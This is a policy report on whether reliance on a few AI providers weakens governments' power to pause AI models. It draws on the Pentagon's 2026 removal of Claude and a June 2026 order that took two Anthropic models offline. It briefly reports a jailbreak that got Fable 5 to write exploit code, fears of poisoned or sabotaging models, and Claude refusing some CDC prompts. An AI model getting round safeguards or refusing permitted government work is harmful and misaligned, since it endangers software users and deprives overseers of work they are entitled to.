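# Dependence on a few AI providers and governments' ability to pause AI

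## What pausing AI means and how dependence could prevent it

Government departments, armed forces, banks and hospitals now do part of their work with large AI models, which are programs that answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on instructions in ordinary language. Most of these institutions buy access from a provider, a company that develops a model and offers it to others, rather than building their own. They cannot look inside the models they use. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time, called frontier models, come from a handful of providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, Perez (2026) argues that a bank or a hospital depends on its AI provider more completely than an airline depends on its aircraft manufacturer, because the airline has its own engineers and flight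 data.

This reliance becomes a safety question when a government wants to stop a model. The model might be helping attackers break into a power grid, or an AI agent (a model that can act through other software) might be doing damage its operator never intended. In 2026 the United States government moved against Anthropic's models twice. The Pentagon set out to remove Claude from its own work, and in June a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to take two models offline for everyone. A state can have such powers and still find them too disruptive to use if its own essential work runs on the model. An opposing view is that a concentrated industry is easier to halt, because a government has fewer companies and data centres to reach.

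Training a model takes thousands of specialised chips and produces a very large set of numbers, the model weights. Inference is running the finished model to do work, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can do it. The leading providers mostly keep their weights private and give customers access to the model over the internet, so they can cut a customer off. Other developers publish their weights. Users of these open-weight models need nothing further from the developer, so an order to the developer does not stop them from running their copies.

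### Four kinds of pause

In this report, a pause means a government order that stops or restricts using, offering or training AI systems for days or longer. Pausing each of these activities burdens different people.

A government can stop its own use of a model by ordering its agencies to stop using it, and their suppliers too through procurement contracts. This disrupts the agencies' work and hurts the public they serve, while the provider loses one customer and everyone else keeps using the model. To comply, an agency has to know which of its products contain the model. Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?*, point out that Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon have all built Claude into products in wide federal use, so an agency may rely on Claude without having signed a contract with Anthropic. The European Union's AI Act puts a comparable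 duty on private users. As Perez explains, an organisation that has reason to think a high-risk system is dangerous must suspend its own use and tell the provider and the authorities, but it has no say in whether the system keeps running elsewhere.

An order to suspend a model for everyone goes to its provider. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The provider loses the revenue, and all its customers lose the service at once, including foreign governments and quite possibly agencies of the state that gave the order. Most of these customers can switch to a rival. Companies therefore dislike such suspensions. In *Deployment Corrections*, an early plan for withdrawing models after release, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) warned that a full shutdown could break customers' applications and drive those customers to competitors.

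If the danger lies in a capability that several models share, the government has to stop every comparable model in its territory. It must reach each provider, the cloud companies that host models, and the owners of any machines running open-weight copies. Users across the whole economy lose service and have no lawful competitor to switch to. Shutting systems down may be easier physically than legally. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, write that it is fairly straightforward technically so long as the systems stay inside data centres. Perez surveyed forty AI laws, bills and frameworks and found that none in force covers the servers that run a deployed system, their processors or the power supply.

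A government can halt the training of new models without switching off existing ones. The order goes to developers and the data centres where they train. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, describes a regime in which states ban training runs above a set amount of computing power but let existing models keep working, which makes a pause less materially disruptive and politically easier. The remaining losses would fall mostly on developers, their investors and those who would have gained from better models. There is also a practical reason to act at this stage, because by Barnett's figures a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A ban on training does nothing about a dangerous model that already exists, so the government would then have to control inference.

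Dependence should therefore most hinder a pause that stops all comparable models, and least hinder one that only halts training. Dependence would still hinder a training halt somewhat, because investors are paying for data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving.

### How dependence could defeat a lawful order

The argument that reliance weakens the power to pause has four steps:

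1. An institution moves essential work to a model.
2. The older systems and staff skills that used to do that work lapse.
3. The cost of stopping the model rises.
4. Officials delay, narrow or reverse an order that the law allows them to give.

After the second step the institution is operationally dependent, meaning it cannot do essential work at an acceptable level without the service. None of the steps removes a legal power or disables an off-switch. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the general point in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an organisation can keep its formal authority and physical access to a system and still find intervention increasingly hard, because it has no workable alternative. They do not think this is inevitable, since independent backups, retained expertise and rehearsed transitions all make intervention easier. The paper is conceptual and contains no measurements,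 so the steps need support from other sources.

The phrase "able to stop it" covers at least three conditions. Legal authority means that a law or contract entitles an official to give the order and obliges the recipient to obey. Technical means exist when someone can carry out the order by revoking credentials, closing accounts or cutting power. A government has practical ability when it can use both, keep essential work going and bear the consequences. The dependence argument concerns only practical ability. If a state also lacks the other two, reliance on providers is not its main problem.

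Dependence has perhaps not been the main obstacle to stopping AI systems so far. Perez had two language models from rival laboratories classify 1,213 recorded incidents of harm from AI. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of them, about 80%. In 632 of those, a stop was possible but absent; 506 lacked legal authority and 126 lacked technical capacity. The split is so uneven partly because a coding rule automatically assigned deepfakes and similar content to the legal category. The figures leave the dependence argument largely untested, because the scheme has no code for a stop that someone held back because the consequences would be too severe. Such a case would be counted with all the other stops that were available but unused. Much of the record also consists of fraud, fabricated media and similar incidents, where stopping the model would not have shut down a hospital or payment system.

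On the first step, Goodwin and Salem describe how delegation grows inside government. Agencies buy AI for the general purpose of supplying "intelligence", which encourages them to delegate a little more each year. People also tend to trust a model's recommendation over human judgement, even when they know the model may be wrong.

Direct evidence for the second step is limited, and the best of it comes from colonoscopy, where software marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. A review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found only one study that measured doctors' unaided skill after they had got used to AI. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres performed without AI. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before the software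 came into routine use and in 22.4% in the three months after. Because the study simply compared the two periods, a change in the mix of patients could account for part of the drop. A prospective trial of 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no significant change in unaided detection after exposure to AI.

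Someone who still does the job every week, then, may keep the skill quite well. But this step in the argument is mostly about agencies that let their old software lapse and don't replace retiring specialists. Those agencies lose capacity however skilled their remaining staff are. The colonoscopy studies don't test this kind of loss, because the doctors in them kept doing colonoscopies.

Stopping an AI system becomes more disruptive as more people depend on it. In two early cases, Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled Galactica, a language model, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues stress that neither had been out long enough for much else to depend on it, and they expected firms to become less willing to withdraw a model as more customers built on it. Officials have another reason to hesitate. A stop immediately harms identifiable people, such as patients whose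 appointments a clinic has cancelled, whereas nobody can see a disaster that does not happen. Barnett similarly predicts that as AI spreads through the economy and the military, the most visible drawbacks of restraining its development will grow, even where the risks of carrying on are larger.

### A threshold for stopping

A rough inequality makes the effect easier to see. Stopping a model is worthwhile when

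p × L > c × T

where p is the probability that the danger is real, L is the loss that stopping would avert, c is the daily cost of the interruption, and T is the number of days until a fallback works or the pause ends. A fallback is a tested way to keep working when a service stops: another model, an older system, or trained staff. Dividing both sides by L gives the threshold directly. A government should stop the model if it believes p to be greater than c × T / L.

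Suppose, hypothetically, that L is $50 billion, c is $200 million and T is five days. The interruption costs $1 billion, and the threshold is 2%. If the same country becomes more dependent, so that c rises to $1 billion and T to 20 days, the interruption costs $20 billion and the threshold rises to 40%. A government that puts the chance of real danger at 10% would stop the model in the first situation but not in the second, even though the danger, the statute and the off-switch are the same.

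On these figures, the second government would be right to leave the model running. Dependence can prevent a pause without making officials timid, because it changes which decision is sensible. If anyone made a mistake, it was not paying for a fallback years earlier. Separately, officials who see c much more clearly than L may be too timid to pause even when p is well above the threshold.

The inequality is crude. It treats every day of interruption as equally harmful, when the first hours may be the worst. Perez compares this to a chemical plant, where an abrupt halt can cause the release that the operators wanted to prevent, so trained staff have to shut the plant down in a set order. L also shrinks with delay, because stopping an AI agent does not reverse the payments it has made or recall the messages it has sent. If half the loss in the example has already happened, the two thresholds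 double to 4% and 80%.

A government can also order less than a full pause. O'Brien and colleagues list intermediate measures that a provider can take: blocking particular users, capping the number of requests, switching off one capability, or keeping access only for a list of safety-critical customers. If exempting those customers cuts c in the dependent country from $1 billion to $400 million, the threshold falls from 40% to 16%, provided they are not the source of the danger. A narrowed order may therefore be sensible, and it is a symptom of dependence only if officials narrowed it further than the danger allowed.

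### Switching and doing without

Switching means replacing one provider's model with another's, while doing without means continuing the work with no comparable model. T can differ greatly between the two.

A second provider helps a great deal when a government stops a single model. An agency that has already tested the rival's model on its own tasks, and has the contract and security approvals in place, might be working again in two days instead of 20. In the invented example, that lowers the threshold from 40% to 4%. The second product must run on a different model, though, and buyers cannot assume it does when several vendors build on Claude.

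Easy substitution can also mean that stopping a model prevents less harm, because the people misusing it can switch to a rival model that can do the same dangerous thing. Anthropic argued along these lines against the June order, saying that other public models offered comparable capability. A second provider therefore lowers T but may also lower L.

A backup model doesn't help when all similar models share the fault. The government must then stop the backup as well, and T becomes the time until older systems or trained staff can take over, or until someone repairs the fault. It is hard to know how often frontier models share faults, but their ordinary errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that almost all pairs of models agree on wrong answers more often than they would if their errors were random. It also found that the errors of more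 accurate models overlap more, even when the models come from different companies and have different designs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 (1 would be a perfect correlation) between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions.

A careful buyer can do somewhat better than chance. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) used the responses of 38 models to estimate how differently each pair produces its text, then used those estimates to pick groups of five. When deciding by majority vote, these groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other equally capable groups.

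*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) challenges this whole line of research, arguing that the amount of excess agreement depends on what the researcher assumes independence looks like and on which models and questions are sampled. Also, two models that miss the same quiz question do not necessarily share a security hole or a dangerous skill. The studies give a reason not to count providers as independent safeguards, but they cannot show how often a government would have to stop all of them together.

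Operating without AI therefore needs its own preparation. Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should have a duty to the public to provide a defined minimum service during an AI interruption, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or keep water flowing. Perez finds that neither existing continuity rules nor AI laws impose such a duty. This standard would shorten T, because T would end when the minimum service works rather than when normal service returns.

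Few studies have measured how people manage without models. The closest case to a state-ordered stop is Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) summarises a study of the ban by Kreitmeir and Raschky, who used data on 36,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub. Experienced developers were no less productive overall, apart from minor slowdowns in simple tasks such as debugging, and less experienced developers produced more and better work. For programmers, c was about zero. But ChatGPT was then less than six months old, and the ban covered only that product, so some developers may have switched to other tools. Software teams that now write much of their code with agents would presumably feel a ban more. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study, followed knowledge workers through four days without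 language models. This is closer to the right test, but office workers can often postpone tasks until the tool comes back, which an emergency ward can't do.

### What would count as evidence

A case supports the argument if officials had clear authority and a working off-switch and believed the danger was serious, but still delayed or granted exemptions because users had no replacement for the model. Across cases, exemptions should go mainly to users without a fallback, and orders should come faster where a fallback exists. The argument is weaker if governments stop models promptly while essential services keep running, or if delays have other causes, such as a court ruling, a repair to the fault, or a change of mind about the danger.

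The federal ban on Anthropic's products in early 2026 came with a six-month phase-out, and the administration later softened it. Goodwin and Salem read this as a sign that the ban came more from institutional pressure than from genuine security concern. They also hold that the government would have been badly placed to respond if the danger had been real. A long phase-out is consistent with either explanation, so determining the motive would also require knowing what reasons officials gave at the time and having some idea of what replacements they had.

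Orders that officials considered but never gave leave even less evidence. An agency could learn more from a drill in which it switches off its model for a day, on a date it chooses, to see how much the outage disrupts its work and whether the fallback starts.

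## The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude, then the only AI model on its classified networks. Anthropic had refused to lift two limits on the military's use of it. On 5 October, 220 days after the order, the BBC reported a Pentagon statement that it had stopped. The government was halting only its own use, and rival models could do similar work. The Pentagon was free to drop a supplier, and it and its contractors ran the software themselves, so the case is mainly evidence about the government's practical ability to stop.

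### How Claude reached classified networks

Anthropic reached military users through Palantir, a data-analysis company with large defence contracts, and Amazon's cloud division, which both already had government security approvals. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, set out the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national-security customers. Anthropic hands over the finished model, and the Pentagon or its main contractor runs it.

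Claude's best-known military use was in the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence from many sources for analysts and commanders. Claude sorted and summarised that intelligence. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*) that the military used it more like a chatbot than an agent. It had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. Because it ran on top of existing software, staff could still read the underlying intelligence without it, though presumably much more slowly.

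Even though nobody objected, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency took 18 months to vet Anthropic before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its rivals ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were still available only on unclassified systems in February 2026, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026).

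The government had more suppliers for unclassified work. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, negotiates government-wide prices through its OneGov programme. In August 2025 it agreed with Anthropic to offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1, and OpenAI made a similar $1 offer for ChatGPT. The low price makes it easy for agencies to try several models, but gives them little financial reason to record who uses them or plan how to stop using them. Hegseth launched GenAI.mil, an AI portal for military staff, in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). States buy separately, and the February order did not cover California's own agreement with Anthropic because President Trump addressed the order to federal agencies.

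### The dispute and the order

The dispute began in autumn 2025 during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

Hegseth held that the law and elected leaders set the limits on the armed forces, and that no supplier should have a veto over them. Officials told Axios that they could not be expected to argue with a company over individual uses before or after an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said in a court declaration that Anthropic had proposed in December that the Pentagon call the company in real time whenever it wanted an exception. He also feared sabotage, and said in a podcast interview covered by Fortune (2026) that a rogue developer could "poison the model" so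 that it gave false answers or ignored instructions.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very serious. The company also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The Pentagon disputed this, claiming that an Anthropic executive had raised concerns about the use of Claude in the US raid on Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela, which the company denied. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

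On 16 February, a senior administration official told Axios, in *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026), that competing models "are just behind" in specialised government work, which complicated an abrupt switch. The official spoke before the order, when the government had no lawsuit to defend, so the remark is some of the better evidence that reliance on Claude was already affecting the Pentagon's plans.

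Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national security, and bar it from government work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next afternoon, Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must stop using its technology immediately, except that agencies such as the Pentagon would have six months. He threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during that time. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government later narrowed this ban to work on defence contracts.

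Talks continued nevertheless. A source told Axios that Michael was on the phone offering Anthropic a deal when Hegseth made his post (*Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"*, 2026). On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close".

### Seven months to switch

Civilian agencies moved within days. On 27 February GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service, and the government's personnel office blocked access. The Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on 3 March. The nuclear weapons agency told its teams to pause work that used Claude. Staff at the health department received instructions on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", after the department had announced that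 it would disable Claude. The department seems to have decided to stop before it knew what depended on Claude. The agencies' speed alone does not show how much work they lost.

The United States went to war with Iran within about a day of the order, and a week later Fortune reported that the military was still using Anthropic's technology there, as AI helped it identify potential targets. Anthropic pointed out in court that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by forbidding contractors to use Claude while requiring the company to keep supplying it for up to six months.

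The deadline then moved twice. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) traces the changes to two memos from Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. Each allowed 180 days, and the second restarted that period.

| Deadline | Where it came from | Days from the deadline to 5 October |
|---|---|---|
| 27 August | Six months from Hegseth's announcement | 39 |
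| 2 September | Davies's memo of 6 March | 33 |
| 29 September | Davies's memo of 2 April | 6 |

The second memo was almost identical to the first but no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". It came a week after Lin had temporarily blocked one of the designations, which may be why Davies dropped the phrase.

*美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), an article on a South Korean news site, put the Pentagon's delay in removing Claude at about two months and attributed it to the number of systems that contained Claude. The dates do not support that figure. The Pentagon was 39 days late by the original deadline and at most six days late by its own revised deadline. It may even have met the revised deadline, because 5 October is when the BBC published the statement and use may have ended earlier.

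It is less clear when Claude left Maven. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). But the BBC's report of 5 October also cited sources who said Claude had been in Maven the week before. Most Maven users may have moved while a few functions had not, or Michael may have been wrong. If the BBC's sources were right, the Pentagon took about seven months to remove Claude from Maven, its most important system.

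### What slowed the removal

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones", but on 27 February the Pentagon had no approved alternative to Claude. OpenAI signed a deal for classified work within hours, but its models had to pass security reviews before they could run on a secret network. Kahn called software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months.

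The reviews are probably similar to Claude's, in which cloud companies and the Pentagon test every new version before anyone uses it. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with earlier results and with human responses. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that on 8 June, 101 days after the order, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude across its classified systems. The delay was in line with estimates made before the ban by people familiar with the dispute, who said it might take three months or longer to get an equally powerful tool onto those networks.

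The Pentagon's engineers also had to reconfigure the data they fed into the new model and check that it behaved as the military expected. Users had to learn its typical mistakes. Kahn, who studies people's tendency to over-trust machines, worried that staff would keep looking for Claude's familiar errors and miss the new model's. Switching in a hurry could therefore cause accidents, and any estimate of the harm from stopping a model should include them along with the lost work.

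Contractors first had to find Claude inside software they had bought from other firms. On 9 July, the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to search their systems, report any use of Claude by 1 August and remove it by 1 September. Breaking Defense explained that even compiling an accurate inventory can be complex.

The government had also left the scope of the ban unclear. Justice Department lawyers told Lin's court that the designation did not stop contractors using Claude on non-military work, or even using an ordinary licence to write software for a military national security system, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Many firms had already cut back their use of Claude more than this required. Ten defence start-ups in one investor's portfolio backed away from Claude for defence work within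 days, according to their investor, quoted in Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. These were small firms with a strong reason to please the Pentagon, and they did not have to get a new model onto a classified network.

Paperwork caused some of the delay. After Davies's April memo, the Air Force took 49 days to issue its own order, which was less than a page long. Its research laboratory took another 49 days to send the July notice, although some contractors had heard earlier. By then, more than half of the 180 days had passed. In an emergency, officials could have cut these 98 days to almost nothing, but they could not have shortened the security testing as easily, because the secrets on those networks would have been just as valuable to an enemy.

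Not all of the delay counts against concentration. Relying on a single model makes it harder to replace, but the model is easier to stop when its use runs through a single gateway. Much of the classified use ran through one company, Palantir, so the Pentagon knew where to start. The contractors' use was spread over a great many firms and products, so the government had to ask people to look for it.

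### The NSA's loss of Mythos 5

In June, parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5. DiMolfetta (2026) reported the loss on 23 June in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* and linked it to the supply-chain dispute. The link is plausible because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, all of which had to remove Anthropic's products.

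Anthropic announced the Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work on 7 April, five weeks after the designation. The NSA began deploying it at around that time, according to news reports that Lin cited. So part of the Pentagon was adopting a new Anthropic model while the rest had orders to remove the old ones. The NSA lost Mythos in June, possibly as a delayed effect of the designation. Another possible cause is that month's export-control order, which led Anthropic to take two models offline. The timing alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

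Whichever order was responsible, the NSA, which defends networks, lost a cyber-defence tool while the United States and its closest intelligence allies were warning that frontier AI could soon speed up both attack and defence. How much this hurt the NSA depends on what it could use instead, and there is no evidence about that.

### What the judges said about reliance

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and the company challenged each designation in a different court, which is why it could win one case and lose the other within a month. Lin, in San Francisco, heard the case under a procurement law for military systems, along with the challenges to Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the case under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

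Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March, but she did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude or stop it from moving to another provider, so the removal could continue. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference in how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". They did not want to make the military prolong its dealings with an unwanted supplier in wartime, though the military was doing so anyway on its own timetable.

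Lin's final ruling, on 27 August, examined the warning in Michael's four-page memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Lin found no evidence that it could. A deployed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot access it to alter it or shut it down. The company also cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, so it had no technical way to enforce the two limits in its contract. The government's lawyers did not contest this. They argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes that tests would miss. They conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, but argued that Anthropic differed from its rivals because the Pentagon could no longer trust it.

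Lin did not accept that lost trust justified measures this broad. She concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by acting to punish Anthropic for criticising them in public, and that they had denied it a fair chance to respond. She thought the government's conduct did not fit a real fear of sabotage, because Hegseth had threatened to compel the company to supply Claude on the grounds that it was essential to national security, and agencies later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos.

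*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends the government's position on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. Thayer argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when a supplier of essential AI reserves control over lawful military uses.

The D.C. Circuit largely took that view on 25 September, upholding the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a national-security risk in the "continued integration" of Claude into its systems, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He described the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of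 Anthropic* (2026). The majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's job. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

Katsas's worry may still be valid even though Lin found that Anthropic has no remote switch, because a model's training can lead it to refuse a task without anyone at the company intervening. This happened on a small scale in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. There might be no time for a fix during a military operation, though the Pentagon tests models partly to catch such behaviour beforehand.

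Lin's finding also implies that a company that cannot shut down the Pentagon's copy of a model cannot obey a government order to do so. A pause on such networks therefore depends on the military and its contractors, since an order to the provider would only stop new versions from arriving.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, warning that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed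 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in November.

### Inability or choice

The courts had to decide whether the government could lawfully exclude Anthropic, not whether the Pentagon could have stopped using Claude sooner. The evidence on the second question is mixed.

The argument that the Pentagon was unable to drop Claude is strongest for the first few months. The Pentagon had only one model on its classified networks and no approved replacement. Its leaders had announced the ban publicly, which gave them a strong political reason to move quickly, but they still missed their own deadline. Michael has since said that relying on one model was a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. He gave the example of a supplier falling behind its competitors, which would leave soldiers with a worse tool.

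The Pentagon could still have stopped using Claude, even without a replacement to switch to. The armed forces worked without Claude until 2024, and it mostly sorted and summarised material that people could read for themselves. Hegseth could have ordered staff to go back to the older methods that night. He chose to keep a useful tool during a war, and said in his announcement that the six months were for "a seamless transition". Nobody tested how much slower or less accurate the work would have been if the Pentagon had stopped at once, so the effect is unknown.

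If the Pentagon's leaders really expected Anthropic to sabotage operations, keeping Claude for six more months during a war was a strange choice, unless they thought they could not fight well without it. Lin inferred that the fear was not genuine. That would fit the continued negotiations and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's remark in September, "We trust Anthropic", which Curi reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (2026). But Michael repeated the next day that the company was still a designated risk.

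A more charitable reading is that the Pentagon worried less about the copies of Claude already on its networks, which had passed their tests and could not change, than about a future version from a supplier it no longer trusted. A gradual exit deals with that worry reasonably well. The government's lawyers eventually argued something close to this, although Michael's original memo had warned of sabotage in the middle of an operation. On this reading, the concern was real but slow-moving, so the phase-out is weak evidence of how the Pentagon would act if a model were dangerous today.

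The Pentagon probably needed months to switch because it depended on Claude, but it kept using Claude in the meantime by choice. By late summer, administrative delay seems to have mattered more than either dependence or choice. If Michael was right that the Maven work had moved months earlier, the Pentagon had stopped using Claude for its most valuable work long before the missed deadline, and what remained was mainly removing it from smaller systems and contractors' software.

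The case therefore gives a loose upper limit of 220 days for T, the number of days until a fallback works, in an orderly switch that covers the last contractor. A usable replacement was available sooner, and in a real emergency the Pentagon could also have skipped the paperwork and accepted more risk in testing. But the case was in one respect easier than an emergency might be, because three rival companies wanted the work and their models had no known fault in common with Claude.

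The Pentagon now has several suppliers, which should make the next switch faster. Michael told a defence conference that he wanted "more than one option, ideally all options", MeriTalk reported. By September he was saying that Maven users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. Doing without AI altogether would be harder. One official told Vincent that staff may not bring work into the official's office unless they have run it through AI at least once. Another said that four hours' work on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a private Claude subscription, because GenAI.mil cannot yet run agents or connect to an inbox. The Pentagon intends to add these capabilities, and as it does, stopping every model at once will disrupt its work more than dropping Claude did.

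## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, while the Pentagon was still testing replacements for Claude, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone worldwide in under five hours. Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. This time the government suspended one company's models for the whole public, so most of the disruption fell on that company's customers.

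### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 above every other model, and above all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software flaws (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5, the version for the general public, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous cybersecurity requests and block them. When a request is blocked, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, which gives vetted organisations Mythos models so they can find and fix flaws in their own software. About 200 firms had access to a Mythos model through Glasswing by early June, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

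Some officials were already uneasy. Several weeks earlier, the government had asked Anthropic to cut off a foreign telecommunications company that it suspected of ties to China, and Anthropic did so. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable's release. Anthropic's side says it told the government about the release several times beforehand and nobody objected.

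Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. They used it to make Fable identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. At least five more companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

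The two sides disagree about what happened next. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. Another told Politico that the export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", as quoted in flyingpenguin's blog post *Amazon Told the White House to Kill Anthropic Fable Model*. A source at Anthropic said that the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take the models down because of a national security threat, with no further details. On either account, Anthropic did not act on the informal demand and took the models down only after Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. with a formal order backed by criminal and civil penalties.

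Anthropic posted a notice of the suspension at 8:50 p.m. Eastern time, three and a half hours after the letter (IsDown, *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Users had lost Fable by about 10 p.m. Amazon's cloud division, which also sold access to the models, told its customers that Anthropic had asked it to cut off all users in all regions (IsDown, *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access*, 2026). The government therefore had to contact only Anthropic, which contacted the few other companies that hosted its models.

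### How a bar on foreigners became a shutdown

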